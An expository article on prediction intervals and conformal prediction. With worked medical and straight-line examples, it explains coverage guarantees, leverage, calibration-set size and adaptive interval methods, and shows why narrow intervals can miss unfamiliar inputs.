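# Conformal prediction and prediction intervals as warnings of unreliable individual predictions, and why they miss outliers

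## What a prediction interval says about one prediction

A prediction interval is a range of numbers that should contain one unknown outcome with a stated probability, often 90% or 95%. For example, a model that forecasts a fall in blood pressure of 12 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit) might give a 95% interval of 10 to 15. Statisticians have long computed such intervals from formulas that assume a particular form for the data. Conformal prediction, a newer family of methods, works with any model and computes intervals by ranking a new case against earlier cases with known outcomes. Where the outcome is a label, such as a diagnosis, it returns a prediction set, which is the group of labels that remain plausible. Users tend to take a wide interval or a long list of labels as a warning that a prediction is doubtful, and a narrow interval or a single label as a sign that it is reliable.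 But an input quite unlike the training data, for which users most need a warning, can also receive a narrow interval or a single label.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who wants to tell a new patient that, given their age, family history and symptoms, a drug should lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Suppose the doctor would choose a different drug if the drop would be less than 10 mmHg. The doctor has to make that choice from one model output for one patient, so the model's average accuracy over thousands of other people matters only as far as it applies to this patient.

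### Two reasons for doubt

Two patients with identical records will still respond differently because of diet, missed tablets and measurement error from the blood pressure cuff. No model that uses only the record can remove this variation. Statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and it exists even for the most ordinary patient.

The prediction is doubtful for a different reason if the patient is 17 and the trial behind the model enrolled nobody under 40. The model can still compute a prediction for her, but nobody has checked whether its relation between age and response holds at her age. The prediction may be badly wrong even if teenagers respond to the drug very consistently. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

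If the outcome is noisy, the doctor can accept the range and plan for both ends of it, but if the patient is unfamiliar, it may be sensible to set the prediction aside or collect data on patients like her. The boundary between noise and ignorance depends on the model, though. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) makes this point with the roll of a die, which is random only for someone who does not track its motion in detail. Similarly, some of the noise in the patients' outcomes would become predictable if their records listed missed tablets.

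Haußmann and colleagues also divide the lack of knowledge by its source. It can come from accidents of the training procedure, from a limited sample, or from a family of models that does not contain the true relation. The remaining source, which they call domain shift, is applying the model where its training data carry no information. Collecting more data of the same kind solves the problem of a limited sample, but it does not correct a wrong family of models, and it does not help with a 17-year-old if every additional patient is over 40.

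Ideally, an interval's single width would reflect all of these sources. Haußmann and colleagues write that whether it reflects domain shift depends on the method, because the calibration of most procedures holds only when new data come from the same source as the old.

### One case or an average

A prediction interval is a range for one future value, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average response of all patients aged 60. Software often prints both, but only the prediction interval concerns a single case. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) insists on keeping the two names separate because a future value is itself random.

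A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Penn State's online course text *SLR Estimation & Prediction* fits a straight line to skin cancer mortality and latitude in 49 US states. At 40 degrees north, the line gives 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all places at that latitude runs from 144.6 to 155.6. The 95% prediction interval for one such place runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide. More data can shrink the confidence interval towards zero width at the centre of the data, but the prediction interval cannot shrink below the spread of individual places.

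Someone who reads the tight interval as a statement about one town will be far too sure. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues reported three preregistered randomised experiments on how people read scientific findings, and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the spread of individual outcomes.

### Coverage, and for whom

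An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the outcome. The user picks an error level, α (alpha), which is the share of misses they accept, so α = 0.1 means a 90% coverage target. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) observe that an interval spanning every possible value never misses but is useless, so they also score methods on the average width of their intervals. The aim is the narrowest interval that still meets the target.

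Coverage over whom, though? Write X for the input (the patient's record), Y for the outcome and C(X) for the interval. Marginal coverage averages over everyone who might walk in:

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional coverage fixes the input at one particular value x and asks for the same thing there:

P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for essentially every x

Barber and colleagues point out that a method with 95% marginal coverage may be right 0% of the time for patients under 25, as long as it does better than 95% for older ones. For example, if 4% of patients are under 25 and the intervals capture none of their outcomes but 99% of everyone else's, overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95%. An audit that pools all patients would pass this method, even though every 22-year-old would get a wrong interval labeled "95%".

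The doctor wants conditional coverage, or something close to it. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee it for every input while keeping the average interval length finite, so many methods guarantee marginal coverage instead.

### Familiar cases, odd outcomes, changed conditions

The marginal guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data, provided the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them all together leaves their joint probability unchanged. For example, a thousand patients from one clinic and the next patient in the same queue are exchangeable if only the order of arrival distinguishes the last patient. This condition is weaker than the usual requirement of independent draws from one distribution. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty methods for models written as explicit equations, name two common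 ways to break it. Data collected over time, such as monthly oil prices, depend on their order, and grouped data, such as forty blood-pressure readings from five people, are related in ways the data may not show.

The word "outlier" is used for two different things that need to be kept separate here. Penn State's *Influential Points* uses it only for a case whose outcome lies far from the model's prediction. A case with an unusual combination of input values has "high leverage" instead, and a case can be an outlier and have high leverage. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Outliers and High Leverage Points*, an outlier is unusual in the vertical direction on a scatter plot, and a high-leverage case is unusual in the horizontal direction.

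A 55-year-old with an unremarkable history whose blood pressure rises by 20 mmHg on the drug is an ordinary input with an unusual outcome. The 17-year-old is an atypical input because the training data contain few or no patients like her. An input can also be atypical only in its combination of values. A height of 150 cm and a weight of 120 kg are each common enough, but the trial may have no patient with both.

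A 90% interval is supposed to miss one outcome in ten, so some odd outcomes at ordinary inputs are expected to fall outside it, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. An atypical input, such as an unusual age, is in the patient's record before the doctor writes the prescription, so a warning about it is possible in principle. The only question is whether the interval's width provides one.

Distribution shift is a property of the whole stream of cases. It means that the process that produced the earlier data differs from the one that produces the cases met in use. If the clinic opens an adolescent service, the mix of inputs shifts. If the manufacturer changes the dose in the tablet, the same kinds of patient keep arriving but their responses shift, and inspecting their records won't reveal the change. An input can be atypical without any shift. If one patient in a thousand has always been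 a teenager, the next teenager is exchangeable with the rest and the marginal coverage guarantee still holds, but her interval may be one of those the guarantee allows to miss.

### The textbook interval for a straight line

The oldest prediction intervals in common use come from fitting a line, and their width does respond to unfamiliar inputs, which makes them a good place to see what such a response is worth. For an input x the interval is

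prediction ± t × s × √(1 + h)

Here s is the typical distance of the data points from the fitted line. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the error level and the number of data points, n. The quantity h is the leverage of the input:

h = 1/n + (x − mean input)² ÷ (sum of squared distances of the n inputs from their mean)

The 1 under the root stands for noise, the scatter of single outcomes around the line. The leverage, h, stands for uncertainty about where the line runs. Penn State derives the sum by adding the two variances. Leverage grows with distance from the middle of the data because the fitted line pivots near there, so a small error in the slope affects predictions far out much more than those near the centre.

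Suppose a line fitted to twenty observations, at the inputs 1 through 20, is y = x with s = 1, and the target is 90%. The mean input is 10.5, the squared distances of the inputs from it sum to 665, and t for twenty points is 1.73.

At x = 10.5 the distance term is zero, so h is 1/20 = 0.05 and the half-width is 1.73 × √1.05, about 1.78. At x = 40, which is 29.5 from the mean, the distance term is 29.5²/665 = 1.31, so h is 1.36 and the half-width is 1.73 × √2.36, about 2.66. The interval at x = 40, twice the largest input in the data, is therefore about 1.5 times as wide as the interval at the centre.

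The interval widens so little because of the 1 under the root, which represents the noise in a single observation. Leverage has a visible effect only when it is large enough relative to that noise. The skin cancer data show the same pattern. Between 40 and 28 degrees north, the confidence interval for the average nearly triples in width, from 11 to 29.9, while the prediction interval goes from 77.7 to 82.5, a 6% increase that a reader would probably miss. The software does mark the result for 28 degrees with an X to denote an unusual input.

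Marks of this kind come from the leverage, h. Lecture notes from UC Irvine give a rule of thumb for a straight-line fit: leverage above 4/n is high and above 6/n extremely high. They add that leverage depends only on the inputs. The printed standard errors imply that h at 28 degrees is about 0.15, above the extreme cut-off of 6/49, or 0.12. In the example with twenty points, the extreme cut-off is 0.3, and an input of 40 has h = 1.36, more than four times as high. The prediction interval formula includes h, which reveals the unfamiliar input, but dilutes its effect.

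### What the widening assumes

If the line is the right model, the dilution is proper. Penn State's conditions are that the relation is linear and that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance at every input. Under these conditions, the interval has 90% coverage at each input, including 40. This is the conditional coverage the doctor wanted. Penn State also says that x should be within the range of the data, but software will calculate an interval for any x.

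Now suppose the true relationship is y = x up to 20 and flat afterwards. Drug effects often follow this pattern, rising with the dose until the receptors are full and then levelling off. The observations at 1 to 20 are the same as before, so the line, s, t and every interval are too.

| Input | Leverage h | Half-width | 90% interval | Truth if the line continues | Truth if flat after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
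| 10.5 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 8.7 to 12.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 1.89 | 18.1 to 21.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 2.21 | 27.8 to 32.2 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.36 | 2.66 | 37.3 to 42.7 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 6.28 | 93.7 to 106.3 | 100 | 20 |

At x = 40 the prediction is 40 and the true value is 20, so the error is more than seven times the interval's half-width. Each further unit of x adds a full unit to the error but only about 0.07 to the half-width.

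The widening accounts only for how far the fitted line at this x might be from the true line, assuming the relation is a straight line. The formula includes uncertainty about the slope through h, but it has no term for the possibility that the relation is not a straight line past 20. In the terms of Haußmann and colleagues, the width reflects the limited sample, but not the wrong family of models or use outside the domain.

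A better calculation on the same twenty points would not help, because the continuing line and the plateau produce identical data up to 20. Any method that uses only those data must give the same interval at 40 in either case, and an interval wide enough for both would be far too wide if the line continues. Checking the residuals (the distances between data and line), as textbooks recommend, would reveal a curve that starts to bend at 12 but not one that starts to bend at 21, after the last data point.

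More data from the familiar range makes the problem worse by narrowing the interval at x = 40. Suppose we measure ten outcomes at each input from 1 to 20 instead of one, and s stays at 1. We then know the slope much more precisely, h at x = 40 drops to 0.14, and the half-width there shrinks from 2.66 to 1.76. The interval at 40 is now narrower than the original one at the centre of the data, but it is just as wrong under the plateau.

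Assuming equal variance causes a milder problem inside the range. The same s is used for every input, so intervals are too narrow where outcomes are noisier and too wide where they are less noisy. Quantile regression, which predicts the upper and lower ends of the interval directly, and ensembles, which compare several models, are meant to vary the width with the input.

The same problems occur with real data. Chatfield, writing about time-series forecasts, reports that more than 5% of later observations typically fall outside 95% intervals. His reasons include non-normal errors, models that change over time, and analysts who search widely for the best-fitting model and then compute intervals as if they had known it from the start. Neural networks that he and a colleague fitted to a standard airline data series had forecast errors about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting.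 He still preferred the theoretical formula where one exists, because it is simple, and thought that intervals widened to a realistic width may be too wide to be of much use.

His starkest example comes from the statistician David Draper, who in 1995 examined ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future under the selected model, the only part analysts normally count, made up just about 20% of the total predictive variance. By that estimate, an interval that included all of the variance would have been a little over twice as wide. The same correction would raise the half-width at x = 40 in the straight-line example to about 6, and the true value of 20 would still lie 14 units outside the interval.

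## Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction measures a fitted model's errors on cases with known outcomes and makes the interval wide enough to cover most of those errors. The model can be good or bad, and unlike the textbook interval, the method does not assume a linear relationship or normally distributed errors.

The method was first used to predict labels rather than numbers. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) assigned a new case to one of two classes using a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only a few of the training cases, called support vectors. They trained it twice, once with each possible label for the new case. Suppose the new case is a handwritten digit, either a 2 or a 7. If it becomes a support vector when labelled 7, and only 5% of all cases are support vectors in that version, then labelling it 7 puts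 it among the oddest 5% of the data. Gammerman and colleagues would then predict 2 with 95% confidence.

They tried this on 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 digits for training and 100 for testing, and the confidence was typically between 90% and 95%. But their procedure mislabeled five of the test digits, while an ordinary support vector machine mislabeled one. So they kept the ordinary machine's labels and used their own procedure only to attach a confidence to them. Conformal prediction still keeps these steps separate, so any model can make the prediction, and a separate calculation determines how wide a range to put around it.

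The historical notes in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describe the later steps. A rank-based version followed in 1999. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman published the split version, which trains the model only once. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing a book with Vovk.

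### The split procedure

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used form. For an error level α it goes like this:

1. Divide the cases with known outcomes at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the model on the training set and then leave it unchanged.
3. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate outcome fits an input according to the model. Higher is worse.
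4. Compute the score of each calibration case, using its true outcome.
5. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest of the n scores.
6. For a new input, keep every candidate outcome whose score is at most q.

If the outcome is a number, the simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the outcome and the model's prediction. Step 6 then keeps every number within q of the prediction, so the interval is

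prediction ± q

Suppose the blood pressure model's four largest errors on 19 calibration patients were 5, 6, 8 and 15 mmHg. With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, which is 8. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the 90% interval runs from 4 to 20, and the doctor who would switch drugs for a fall below 10 cannot rule out a fall that small. If the largest error had been 150 instead of 15, q would still be 8 and the interval would be the same.

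If the outcome is a label, the usual starting score is one minus the probability the model gives that label. A calibration case scores 0.1 if the model gave its true label a probability of 0.9, and 0.95 if the probability was 0.05. Suppose the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.7. Step 6 then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A patient for whom the model gives pneumonia 0.5, bronchitis 0.35 and asthma 0.15 gets a prediction set of two labels. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the set has one label. If there are four diagnoses at 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the set is empty because no label reaches 0.3.

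Angelopoulos and Bates use the same method on photographs, with about 500 calibration images, and show three pictures of fox squirrels whose prediction sets grow as the pictures get harder to recognize. They describe the size of the set as an indicator of the model's certainty. When the score is the absolute error, the width of an interval can't indicate certainty because it is 2q for everybody, but scores that adapt to the input can make the width vary.

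### Why the target is met

The proof of the guarantee uses only the ranks of the scores. Let S be the score of the new case with its true outcome, which is not yet known, and assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

1. The interval or set contains the true outcome exactly when S ≤ q. This is just step 6 of the procedure.
2. S ≤ q exactly when S is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, the n calibration scores and S itself.
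3. The new case is equally likely to have the smallest score, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so the probability that S is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). **This line uses exchangeability, and no other line does.**
4. Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the coverage is also no higher than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If some scores are equal, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound requires breaking ties at random.

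In line 3, exchangeability makes the new patient's score equally likely to be any of the n + 1 scores. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) state this formally in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* as the property that, given the values without their order, each entry is a uniform draw from them. Their example of data that are exchangeable but not independent is a pair of zeros and ones in which (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. The two entries tend to differ, so knowing one helps to guess the other, but both orders are equally likely.

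The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. If the model is terrible, the calibration scores are large, so q is large and the intervals are wide, but 90% of them still contain the outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of scores that are random noise. The resulting sets contain a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. So 90% coverage is not evidence that the sets are useful.

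The training cases don't appear in the argument either. They could come from another hospital or another decade, as long as the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable. But the calibration cases must not be used for training. A model trained on them will fit them better than it fits anyone new, so the new patient's score is more likely than the others to be among the largest. Line 3 then fails, and the intervals are too narrow.

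The proof gives the new patient's input no special role. Line 3 applies to a patient before anyone knows who she is or has looked at her record. Once the doctor knows that the patient is 17, the proof no longer guarantees that her score is equally likely to have any rank.

### How many calibration cases

When n is small, the rounding in step 5 can make the interval infinite. At α = 0.1, 19 calibration cases give (n + 1)(1 − α) = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. With 9 cases the product is 9, so q is the largest score. With 8 cases the product is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only 8 scores. The procedure then sets q to infinity, and the interval is the whole number line.

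With 8 calibration cases, a 90% interval has to be infinite. The new score has a one in nine chance, about 11%, of being larger than all 8 calibration scores, so even the largest of them would give an interval with only 89% coverage. A finite interval requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 cases for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

The 90% is an average over new patients and over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. For any one calibration set, q is fixed, and the share of future patients whose scores fall below it may be more or less than 90%, even when the interval is finite. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this share, which Vovk published in 2012. When scores don't tie, it is a beta distribution (a standard family of distributions for proportions) with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

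The smallest sets require no special formula. With ten calibration cases, q is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage will be below 85% exactly when all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of the population's scores, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. The table uses the beta distribution for the rest, all at α = 0.1.

| Calibration cases n | (n + 1) × 0.9 | Score used as q | Average coverage | Chance that one calibration set gives coverage under 85% |
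|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 | none, q is infinite | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 9 | 9th (the largest) | 90% | 23% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10th (the largest) | 90.9% | 20% |
| 19 | 18 | 18th | 90% | 20% |
| 50 | 45.9 | 46th | 90.2% | 11% |
| 200 | 180.9 | 181st | 90.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 900.9 | 901st | 90.0% | under 0.01% |

The average barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while the last column falls from nearly a quarter to almost zero. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes, because the coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

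Hospitals often don't have 1,000 spare cases with a confirmed diagnosis. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size. They argue that the claim is true on average over repeated recalibrations with fresh cases. But a clinic would calibrate once and use the same q for every patient, so if q were too small, it would be too small for all of them.

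They tested this on a public collection of microscope images of colon tissue, in which the model has to recognise nine tissue types. They trained it on 10,000 images, split part of the rest into many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 images, and measured the coverage each set gave on the remaining images. The target was 90%. With sets of 10 images, average coverage was above the target, consistent with the theorem, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

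The 19% is close to the 20% that the beta distribution predicts, so the experiment supports the theory. The images for calibration and testing came from one collection split at random, so exchangeability held and the bad sets were due to chance. A real clinic could also get a bad set by chance, and its patients may differ from its calibration cases.

Kladny and colleagues also discuss a stronger guarantee from Vovk that holds for a single calibration set. It bounds the chance that coverage falls more than a chosen amount below the target. For ten cases and a drop to 85%, the bound is that same 20%, which is correct but not reassuring. They conclude that this guarantee is useful only for very large calibration sets. The table is somewhat more encouraging, since 200 cases already reduce the risk of falling below 85% to 1.5%, but keeping coverage within a point or two of the target takes many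 more.

### Refitting the model for every candidate outcome

The split procedure gives up part of the data to calibration, and with only forty patients that hurts twice. The model learns from fewer cases, and q comes from few scores. Full conformal prediction, the older form, uses all n cases for both jobs. To decide whether a candidate outcome y belongs in the interval for a new input x, it pretends that y is the truth:

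1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n known cases.
2. Train the model on all n + 1 cases.
3. Compute the score of every one of the n + 1 cases under this model.
4. Keep y if its score is among the k smallest, with the same k as before.

The procedure then repeats with the next candidate. Equivalently, y stays if the fraction of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as its own is greater than α. This fraction is the conformal p-value of y. The split version also has a p-value, which uses the scores of the calibration cases instead of the refitted scores.

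The proof carries over if the training algorithm ignores the order of its data. When y is the true outcome, the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, and with such an algorithm their scores are too, so the new case again has an equal chance of every rank. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe the prediction set as the result of testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that the enlarged data set is exchangeable. The set contains the candidates for which the test does not reject this hypothesis. They add that an algorithm that depends on the order of its data can still give a valid set if the score is compared with its values under every possible reordering of the cases, which takes far more computation.

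Full conformal prediction takes a lot of computation. With ten possible diagnoses, each new patient requires ten rounds of training. If the outcome is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so in practice one tries a fine grid of them. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) describes the computation as prohibitive even for data sets of moderate size, except in special cases such as linear regression, where a shortcut replaces the refitting. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) presents split conformal prediction as an alternative for this reason. Methods in between, such as cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+, train the model several times on different parts of the data, so that every case serves for both training and calibration.

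An objection similar to that of Kladny and colleagues applies to the full version, because its coverage is also an average over data sets that the user doesn't have. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, cites an earlier construction in which the data set is bad with probability α, and coverage given a bad data set is essentially zero. Such a method meets a 90% target on average, but one user in ten gets intervals that almost never contain the outcome. Amann proves that this cannot persist in large samples if the scores stay bounded and are stable, meaning that removing one training case barely changes them. The result requires a slightly widened set and describes what happens as the data set grows, so it is less useful to someone with thirty patients.

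### Both versions on the straight line

In the straight-line example, the line fitted to one observation at each input from 1 to 20 is y = x, with a typical error s of 1. Nineteen further cases from the same range can serve as the calibration set. If the 18th smallest of their absolute errors is 1.8, split conformal prediction gives the interval x ± 1.8 at every input. The interval at x = 40 runs from 38.2 to 41.8, as wide as the one at x = 10.5. The textbook interval, by contrast, widened by half over that distance.

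Full conformal prediction with the same least-squares line (the line with the smallest sum of squared errors) behaves quite differently, because the candidate outcome takes part in the fit. A point far from the other inputs acts on the line like a hand at the end of a long lever. Suppose we add a point at input x and call e the distance that remains between this point and the line after refitting. The least-squares equations say that the refitted line has moved by h × e at x itself, where h is the leverage from the textbook formula. If the candidate was a distance D from the old line, then D = e + h × e, and so

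e = D ÷ (1 + h)

At x = 40, h is 1.36. Refitting with a candidate 4 units above the old line pulls the line towards it, leaving an error of about 1.7. With the twenty observations used in the table below, two of the old points then have larger errors, so the method keeps the candidate.

The old observations pay for this. At an old input xᵢ the refitted line moves by g × e, where

g = 1/20 + (xᵢ − 10.5)(x − 10.5) ÷ 665

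and 10.5 and 665 are the mean input and the sum of squared distances from before. If x is so far out that g is above 1 or below −1 for some old observation, then the line moves further away from that observation than the distance that still separates it from the new point. For a sufficiently extreme candidate, this old observation then has the larger error.

With 20 old cases, two such observations are enough to make the interval infinite. Here k is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19, so a candidate stays if its error is among the 19 smallest of 21. This means that at least two old errors must be as large as its own. The observation at input 20 qualifies first. Its g is 0.05 + 9.5(x − 10.5)/665, which passes 1 at x = 77. The observation at input 1 is next, because the two ends of the line move in opposite directions as it tilts. Its g is 0.05 − 9.5(x − 10.5)/665, which reaches −1 at x = 84.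 Beyond that point two old errors exceed the new one however extreme the candidate is, in either direction, so the interval must be the whole number line.

We can check this with an example in which the observations at inputs 1 to 4 lie 0.6 above, below, below and above the line y = x. The next four groups of four inputs follow the same pattern, with errors of 1.7, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5. The positive and negative errors cancel in each group, so least squares gives exactly y = x, and s is 1.00.

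| Input | Textbook 90% interval | Split conformal | Full conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 8.7 to 12.3 | 8.7 to 12.3 | 8.6 to 12.4 |
| 20 | 18.1 to 21.9 | 18.2 to 21.8 | 18.0 to 22.0 |
| 40 | 37.3 to 42.7 | 38.2 to 41.8 | 35.5 to 44.3 |
| 60 | 56.2 to 63.8 | 58.2 to 61.8 | 49.8 to 69.3 |
| 80 | 75.0 to 85.0 | 78.2 to 81.8 | 49.1 to 147.4 |
| 100 | 93.7 to 106.3 | 98.2 to 101.8 | every number |

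The three methods agree within the range of the data and differ outside it. The threshold at x = 84 depends only on the inputs, but the shape of the prediction set near it depends on the errors. With these twenty observations, the set just past 84 extends to infinity in both directions but excludes an interval of values below the line. This gap closes at about x = 88. A program that reports only the two ends of the set would give the whole number line from x = 84 onwards.

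An infinite interval is an obvious warning, but full conformal prediction gives one only at inputs far outside the data. At x = 80, four times the largest input in the data, the interval is still finite, from 49 to 147. If the true relation is flat after 20, the outcome there is 20, and the interval misses it.

The widening also comes from least squares, not from the conformal procedure. If the model predicted the mean of all outcomes at every input, full conformal prediction would return the same interval at every x, as the split version does. More data from the familiar range means the warning appears only at more distant inputs. With ten observations at each input from 1 to 20, the refitted line is ten times harder to move, k is 181 out of 201, and an extreme candidate stays in the interval only if at least twenty old errors are as large as its own. The ten observations at input 20 and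 the ten at input 1 have errors that large only when x reaches 714.

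## Making intervals and sets wider for harder inputs

When the score is the absolute error, every patient gets an interval of the same width. For the width to show which predictions are doubtful, the score must adapt to the input. Coverage still holds, because its proof works for any score chosen without using the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates present conformal prediction as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one, but harder cases get wider intervals only if that measure is higher for them.

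### Dividing the error by a difficulty estimate

Let d(x) be a positive number that estimates the size of the model's error at input x. The normalised score is

score = |outcome − prediction| ÷ d(x)

and the interval after calibration is

prediction ± q × d(x)

All patients share the multiplier q, but d(x) is their own. The largest errors among the 19 calibration patients were 5, 6, 8 and 15 mmHg. Suppose these four patients had difficulty estimates of 2, 2, 4 and 3. Their scores are then 2.5, 3, 2 and 5, and if the other fifteen scores are all below 2, the 18th smallest is 3. So q is 3. Two new patients both have a predicted fall of 12 mmHg, with difficulty estimates of 0.5 and 2:

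| New patient | Prediction | Difficulty estimate | Interval with the absolute error | Interval with the normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.5 | 4 to 20 | 10.5 to 13.5 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 4 to 20 | 6 to 18 |

The doctor would switch drugs if the fall were less than 10, and can now keep patient A on this drug but has reason to hesitate over patient B.

Doubling every difficulty estimate would halve every score and reduce q to 1.5, leaving the intervals unchanged. Calibration therefore sets the overall scale, while the four-to-one ratio between the two widths comes from the difficulty estimates alone. If the estimates for A and B were mistakenly swapped, their interval widths would be swapped too.

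### Where the difficulty estimate comes from

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, trace the normalised score to work by Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk in 2008. The usual way to estimate difficulty is to train a second model to predict the first model's absolute errors from the input. The second model has to be trained on the training cases, because using the calibration cases would break the guarantee. But the first model was fitted to the training cases, so its errors on them are smaller than on new cases. A large neural network may fit them almost perfectly. The second model then predicts errors close to zero everywhere, calibration compensates with a large q, and the widths hardly reflect difficulty. Setting aside a third part of the data for the second model would avoid this, but would leave fewer cases for training the first model and for calibration.

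A few calibration cases with very small difficulty estimates can inflate q for everyone. For example, a case with an error of 1 and an estimate of 0.01 has a score of 100. A common remedy is to add a constant γ to every estimate. With γ = 1, the estimates of 0.5 and 2 become 1.5 and 3, so patient B's interval is twice as wide as patient A's instead of four times as wide. Romano and colleagues used γ = 1 in their experiments, after dividing the outcomes by their average size, and found that this worked considerably better than using no constant. But the constant also reduces the differences in width that a reader would use as a warning. On their scale, an input with an estimated error of zero still gets an interval half as wide as one whose estimated error equals the average size of the outcomes.

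A difficulty estimate can also come from nearby training cases, using either the average error of the closest ones or the average distance to them. Romano and colleagues used the average error of the closest 11 in one of their comparisons. The two estimates can disagree completely, because the neighbours' errors don't show how far away the neighbours are. Distance measures how sparse the data are, not how noisy they are. It also requires a sensible way to compare records, such as a rule for how many years of age count as much as 10 mmHg of initial blood pressure.

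A third way to set d(x) is to train an ensemble of models on resampled versions of the training data and take the standard deviation of their predictions. This spread is large where the data do not constrain the predictions much. It can be small where outcomes are noisy but plentiful, because many noisy cases are still enough to estimate the average outcome well. It also does not reflect errors that all the models share.

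### Conformalized quantile regression

A model can predict the two ends of the interval directly, rather than predicting an outcome and then guessing the error. Quantile regression does this by penalizing errors above and below the prediction differently in training. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which an outcome exceeds its prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The total penalty is smallest when about 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction. A second output with the penalties reversed estimates the 5% quantile, and the two outputs form a 90% interval.

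Such intervals have no guarantee on a finite sample, and Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the actual coverage of neural-network quantiles ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%. Their own method, conformalized quantile regression, corrects the two ends with calibration cases. If low(x) and high(x) are the predicted ends, the score is

score = the larger of low(x) − outcome and outcome − high(x)

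The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, counted as negative if the outcome lies inside. The corrected interval runs from low(x) − q to high(x) + q. Suppose the quantile model gives patient A 11 to 13 and patient B 7 to 20, and q is 0.5. The intervals become 10.5 to 13.5 and 6.5 to 20.5. If the original intervals were too wide on the calibration cases, q would be negative and both would shrink. The correction is the same number of mmHg for everyone, so the difference in width between the patients still comes from the quantile model. Unlike the normalised interval, patient B's interval need not be symmetric around 12, which helps when large falls are more common than small ones.

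Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 public data sets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals and the strength of concrete, with 20 random splits of each. All the conformal methods had about 90% coverage. With random forests, the average interval length was 2.24 times the average size of the outcome for the constant-width method, 1.82 for the normalised score and 1.41 for conformalized quantile regression. Neural networks gave almost the same figures. Part of the advantage of conformalized quantile regression probably came from tuning its quantile levels, which the other methods don't have. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) found that conformalized quantile regression also typically gives tighter intervals than a similar method published in the same year. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process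 Rates* (2026) adopts it because plain split intervals have a fixed length.

A shorter average interval is evidence that the width follows the noise in the data, because a method can shorten intervals specifically for less noisy inputs only if it can distinguish them from noisier ones. It is weak evidence about rare inputs, which barely affect the average.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, object that quantile regression captures only noise and ignores what the model doesn't know. They add a term for ensemble spread:

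prediction ± (γ₁ × noise estimate + γ₂ × ensemble spread)

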